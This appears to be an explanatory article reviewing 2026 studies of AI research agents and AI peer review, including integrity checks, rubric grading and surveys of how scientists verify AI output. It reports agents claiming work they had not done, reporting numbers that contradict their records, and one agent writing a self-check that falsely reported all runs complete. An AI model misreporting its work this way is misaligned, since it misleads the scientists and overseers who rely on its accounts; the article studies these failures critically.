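Each agent could call on an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form, and could send drafts to three outside reviewing tools. The AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts raised later. For example, Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper about tables, called its main conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The AI reviewer had already objected that failing with six hand-designed statistics did not show that nothing would work.

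The agents usually responded to objections like this by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. For example, the claim that no detector can work becomes a claim that these six did not work on these datasets. This is honest and answers the objection, but it does not help answer the research question. David Africa, who graded the paper on personas, noticed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

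The researcher with the reading-app study could do the same. She could answer the criticism about treating 240 pupils as independent by writing that her result describes only the twelve schools in the study. That statement would be hard to dispute, but she still wouldn't know whether the app works. The number of criticisms an author has dealt with is therefore a poor measure of how much a critique improved the research.

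Part of the problem was that the AI reviews listed the most serious faults alongside many small ones, and the agents gave all the faults similar weight. The agents also handled disagreement between reviewers poorly. Both cited one outside tool's recommendation to accept early drafts in their final reports, although the other reviewers were much more negative.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI systems may already be better at judging research than at doing it, since the AI reviewer rejected every draft of two bad papers. But they admit they can't tell whether it was recognising poor quality or would have rejected anything. Indiscriminate rejection is a real possibility, because Ho and colleagues found that strict instructions made most models reject sound and unsound plans alike. Asking the same AI reviewer to judge the human authors' papers would be a better test, since a reviewer that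 can recognise quality should score those higher.

### Conditions that any good paper must meet

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to grade open-ended research with less reliance on overall impressions. They recruited ten scientists, nearly all of whom work or have worked at US national laboratories. The scientists proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and said what each would have to do to succeed. As far as they knew, nobody had published any of these follow-ups. An AI system expanded the proposals into detailed instructions and rubrics, which the scientists corrected in 112 places. For instance, the first draft for one problem required improvement on the "vast majority" of five test cases. The final version required improvement on at least four for the top result, and counted a case only if the new method needed at most half as many measurements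 as the old ones.

These are meant to be *necessary conditions*, which any good follow-up has to meet but which a poor one might meet too. They are easier to check than overall quality because a single violation is enough to fail a paper, and because scientists can write them down before seeing any results, without knowing what the best answer looks like. In the reading trial, the researcher could require random assignment of schools, equal time for both groups, and a test that does not resemble the app's exercises. Even a trial that meets all three might study a question that nobody cares about.

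Lee and colleagues tested how far this approach goes. They showed scientists AI-written follow-ups to their own papers, without naming the agent behind each one, and compared the scientists' comments with the verdicts of the AI judge that applied the rubrics:

| Subject of the scientists' comments | Comments | Covered by the rubrics | Judge agreed, where covered | Covered and agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
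| Whether the paper achieved what the scientist had asked for | 41 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Major weaknesses | 133 | 94% | 83% | 78% |
| Quality and impact compared with the original paper | 73 | 75% | 64% | 48% |

The last column, derived from the two before it, shows how quickly agreement between the rubrics and the scientists' opinions falls as the question gets broader. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had led to the new method. The judge had given the same paper full credit for discussing earlier work because it included such a discussion.

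The perfect agreement in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because all of the agents' papers failed their rubrics. A judge that failed every paper would also agree with any dissatisfied scientist.

### None of 135 papers

Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, with no time limit. They knew in advance what conditions their papers had to meet. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed a separate integrity check, which tested, among other things, whether the reported numbers matched the agent's own records. The most common failures were a mismatch between the paper and its code (90 papers), numbers that contradicted the evidence (85) and claims of work the agent had not done (68).

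Only three agents had any paper that passed the integrity check. Passing required a perfect score, which makes a small rate of error costly. Each paper faced about 18 integrity criteria, so the chance of passing can be estimated by treating the criteria as independent:

| Agent | Integrity criteria met | Expected to meet all 18 | Papers that met them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 67% | 11 of 15 (73%) |
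| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 16% | 4 of 15 (27%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 12% | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | Under 0.1% | 0 of 15 |

More papers passed than expected because an agent's failures tended to fall in the same papers. A strict standard makes sense for integrity, since a reader who finds one false claim has reason to doubt the rest. But under such a standard, "none of 135" doesn't show that the papers were equally bad. GPT-6 Astra met 83.6% of the criteria for the research itself, while the weakest agent met 44.3%.

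Agents could also check their own work up to five times, but they accepted it too readily. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 attempts and found this fault in 58. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then wrote a second program to check that everything had finished. This program used the launcher's list instead of the original plan, so it missed the four omitted experiments and reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete.

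### Real numbers in the wrong place

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined 211 numerical results from 18 of the papers and found 53 that the agents' files did not support. Of these, 47 appeared in the files, but as the result of a different experiment, model or measure. One agent reported a standard deviation as an error rate. Another number matched only a line recording how long a step had taken. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that about 81% of unsupported numbers were of this kind.

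Searching the files for a number, the obvious test, accepted 87 to 95% of the unsupported ones. As with a quotation in a critique, finding the number doesn't show that it supports the claim.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the files. It confirmed 85 of the 211 results, and people agreed with 78 of those. But most of the results it could not confirm were also genuine, so deleting every unconfirmed number would remove more good results than bad ones. A language model given the same evidence accepted nearly all the genuine results, but also 19 of the 47 that came from the wrong place.

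They also had a second AI judge, Claude Opus 5.5, repeat the integrity check on 30 papers. The original judge, GPT-6 Astra, had passed six of them, and the second judge passed twelve. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, so the original ranking does not seem to come only from an OpenAI model favouring OpenAI agents. However, the count of 114 failures depends a good deal on which model judges the papers.

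Kirgis and colleagues saw nothing comparable in their two main runs. They found five cases in which a helper agent invented or misreported results, and the main agent caught all five. The researchers had told it to double-check its helpers, which may have made a difference. They were also looking mainly for deliberate misrepresentation, while the check in *Into the Unknown* failed papers for any careless mismatch.

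### An AI review for every paper

At the AAAI-26 conference, AI critiques went to people rather than agents. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers added one clearly labelled AI review, with no score or recommendation, to each of 22,977 papers. Every paper also had at least two human reviews. The AI reviews took less than a day to produce and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered.

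The system examined each paper's overall argument, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in five stages. It could run code to test the mathematics and search the web for related work. It then combined its findings into a draft review, checked the draft for unsupported claims and errors, and revised it. Another model looked for problems such as a missing section or a remark that revealed an author's identity, and a person checked what it flagged. The organisers also read the output for the first 30% of papers before continuing. These checks could catch an improper review, but nobody verified the scientific claims in all 22,977 reviews.

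To test the system, the team planted 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. The full system found 63.9% of them, compared with 42.9% for the same kind of model given a single prompt. It did best on errors of correctness (76.4%) and worst on errors about a paper's significance (44.8%). The stage devoted to significance had found 53.2% of the significance errors, so the system dropped some of them when it combined its findings. The test did not measure how many false criticisms the system also made.

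### What authors and reviewers thought

The organisers invited authors and committee members to rate both kinds of review and received 5,834 responses. Respondents said how far they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. These are eight of the differences in average rating:

| | AI reviews compared with human reviews |
|---|---|
| Finding technical errors | 0.67 better |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | 0.61 better |
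| Suggesting improvements to presentation | 0.54 better |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | 0.49 better |
| Thoroughness | 0.48 better |
| Overemphasising minor issues | 0.38 worse |
| Making technical errors | 0.22 worse |
| Giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |

Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. In written comments, they most often praised the practical advice on revising a paper. Their most common complaint was that the AI reviews judged novelty and importance badly. Others said the reviews were too long, focused on trivial points or misread equations and tables. Some feared that a mistaken review could mislead the people making decisions, or that authors would start writing for the AI instead of for readers.

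The ratings may favour the AI reviews for reasons unrelated to their quality. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors rated both kinds of review 0.2 on average and committee members rated both 0.8, the AI reviews would score about 0.22 points higher even though neither group preferred them. The mix of respondents can't explain the largest differences, and Biswas and colleagues report that authors favoured AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. But authors also had a reason to resent the human reviews, which could get their papers rejected. Authors gave only 575 responses about AI reviews, at most one for every forty papers, and people with strong opinions were probably more likely to reply.

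A more basic limit is that people can feel helped by incorrect criticism. Respondents thought the AI reviews were better at finding technical errors and also more likely to make them. Nobody established which of the reported errors were real, so respondents could have counted convincing false alarms as discoveries. Even a criticism the author knows is wrong can be useful. For example, an author wrongly accused of not correcting for a known bias may realise that the explanation of the correction is hard to find and move it. The author would be right to call the review useful, but a reader who believed it would be misled. Kim and colleagues' expert ratings are better evidence on correctness, because their raters had to judge it separately for each criticism.

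The effect on decisions is also unclear. Only 13.8% of the committee members who responded said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. Every paper received an AI review, so there is no comparison group without one.

### A trial with a comparison group

An earlier trial at the ICLR 2025 conference did have such a group. Biswas and colleagues list it among the few live studies before theirs. Nitya Thakkar and colleagues built a system that commented on the human reviews, not the papers. It pointed out remarks that were vague, unprofessional or based on a misunderstanding, and suggested improvements. The researchers chose at random which reviews were eligible for feedback.

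More than 20,000 reviews received the feedback, and 27% of the reviewers who got it revised their reviews. The revisions added about 80 words on average, and people who compared the old and new versions blind found the new ones more informative. Reviewers selected for feedback also had longer discussions with authors, and because the selection was random, the feedback is the likely cause.

Longer and clearer reviews are not necessarily more accurate. A reviewer who gets such feedback might replace the complaint that a draft overstates the app's effectiveness with a precise claim about one sentence, and that claim could be false. The author could at least check the new claim, which wasn't possible with the original complaint.

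### How scientists check AI in daily work

Conferences have formal rules for reviewing, but most scientists who use AI decide for themselves how much to check. OpenAI's study *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. For the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise.

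Scientists may have checked some of the two-thirds of answers they didn't follow up on, because running the code or opening the cited paper leaves no trace in the conversation. Some follow-ups also involve no checking, such as a request for a shorter paragraph. The pattern is more informative than the figure because it suggests that scientists pay more attention to the harder requests.

*科学家拿AI干什么？* (智东西, 2026), a Chinese summary of the study, reports that 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas. In 36% of the messages about ideas, they asked it to improve an idea they already had, and in 23%, to propose questions. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports that over a quarter of the scientists used it to assess manuscripts, although many journals restrict or forbid this in peer review.

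The study also surveyed 251 of the scientists. They estimated that coding would take nearly three times as long without AI, and developing ideas twice as long. This fits the prediction that people report the most benefit where they can test an answer quickly, but the estimates are only the impressions of people who had chosen to use ChatGPT. Chris Liao, one of the researchers, says it is still unknown how many AI-generated ideas end up in finished papers. About 45% of those surveyed said the time spent checking and correcting answers limited AI's value to them.

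A survey of 637 scientists by Google and MIT researchers also suggests that checking takes up some of the time AI saves. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports that scientists save nearly seven hours a week with AI. Codreanu told *Scientific American* that, of those who save time, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking and 46% spend more than a quarter. A quarter of seven hours is an hour and 45 minutes.

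Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that 41% of respondents in the same survey said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. A longer list of hypotheses may contain better ideas, but a laboratory that can test only ten of them has to choose without results, which is the kind of judgment experts make least reliably. Hall notes that the survey recruited people through online panels, so it may include too many frequent AI users.

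*Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, from the nonprofit AI institute Ai2, reports interviews with 17 scientists, several of whom compare AI answers with the original publications. They worry about confident answers with subtle mistakes, and about tools that find only the studies supporting a favoured hypothesis. Comparing an answer with its sources can expose mistakes, but it can't reveal studies the tool left out. Seventeen people are too few to show how common this checking is, and people may check less than they say.

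### Errors that leave no record

All these records share a blind spot, which is that scientists can report only the errors they noticed. Suppose two scientists each get 100 answers from an AI system, and 20 of each person's answers are wrong. One checks carefully and the other glances at them:

| | Careful scientist | Hasty scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Errors noticed | 15 | 3 |
| Errors that remain in the work | 5 | 17 |
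| Accuracy the scientist would report | 85% | 97% |

The hasty scientist would report in a survey that the system is more accurate and saves more time. If people check less as they come to trust AI, satisfaction could rise while more errors get through. But a fall in reported errors could also mean that the systems are improving. A survey can't distinguish these cases without a separate measure of the errors that remain. *Into the Unknown* was unusual because its agents had to hand over their code and logs, so other researchers could find errors that the first judges had not examined individually.

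A scientist can check an AI's work by working out part of the answer independently. Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* describes how the physicist Matthew Schwartz supervised an AI system on a paper that he thinks would otherwise have taken three to five months. The work took two weeks, during which he spent over 50 hours on oversight and reviewed 110 drafts. He also checked the results against his own calculations, which he didn't show to the model so it couldn't adjust its answers to match. This could reveal convincing but wrong results, but only in the parts he calculated himself, and only because he knew enough physics to do the calculations.
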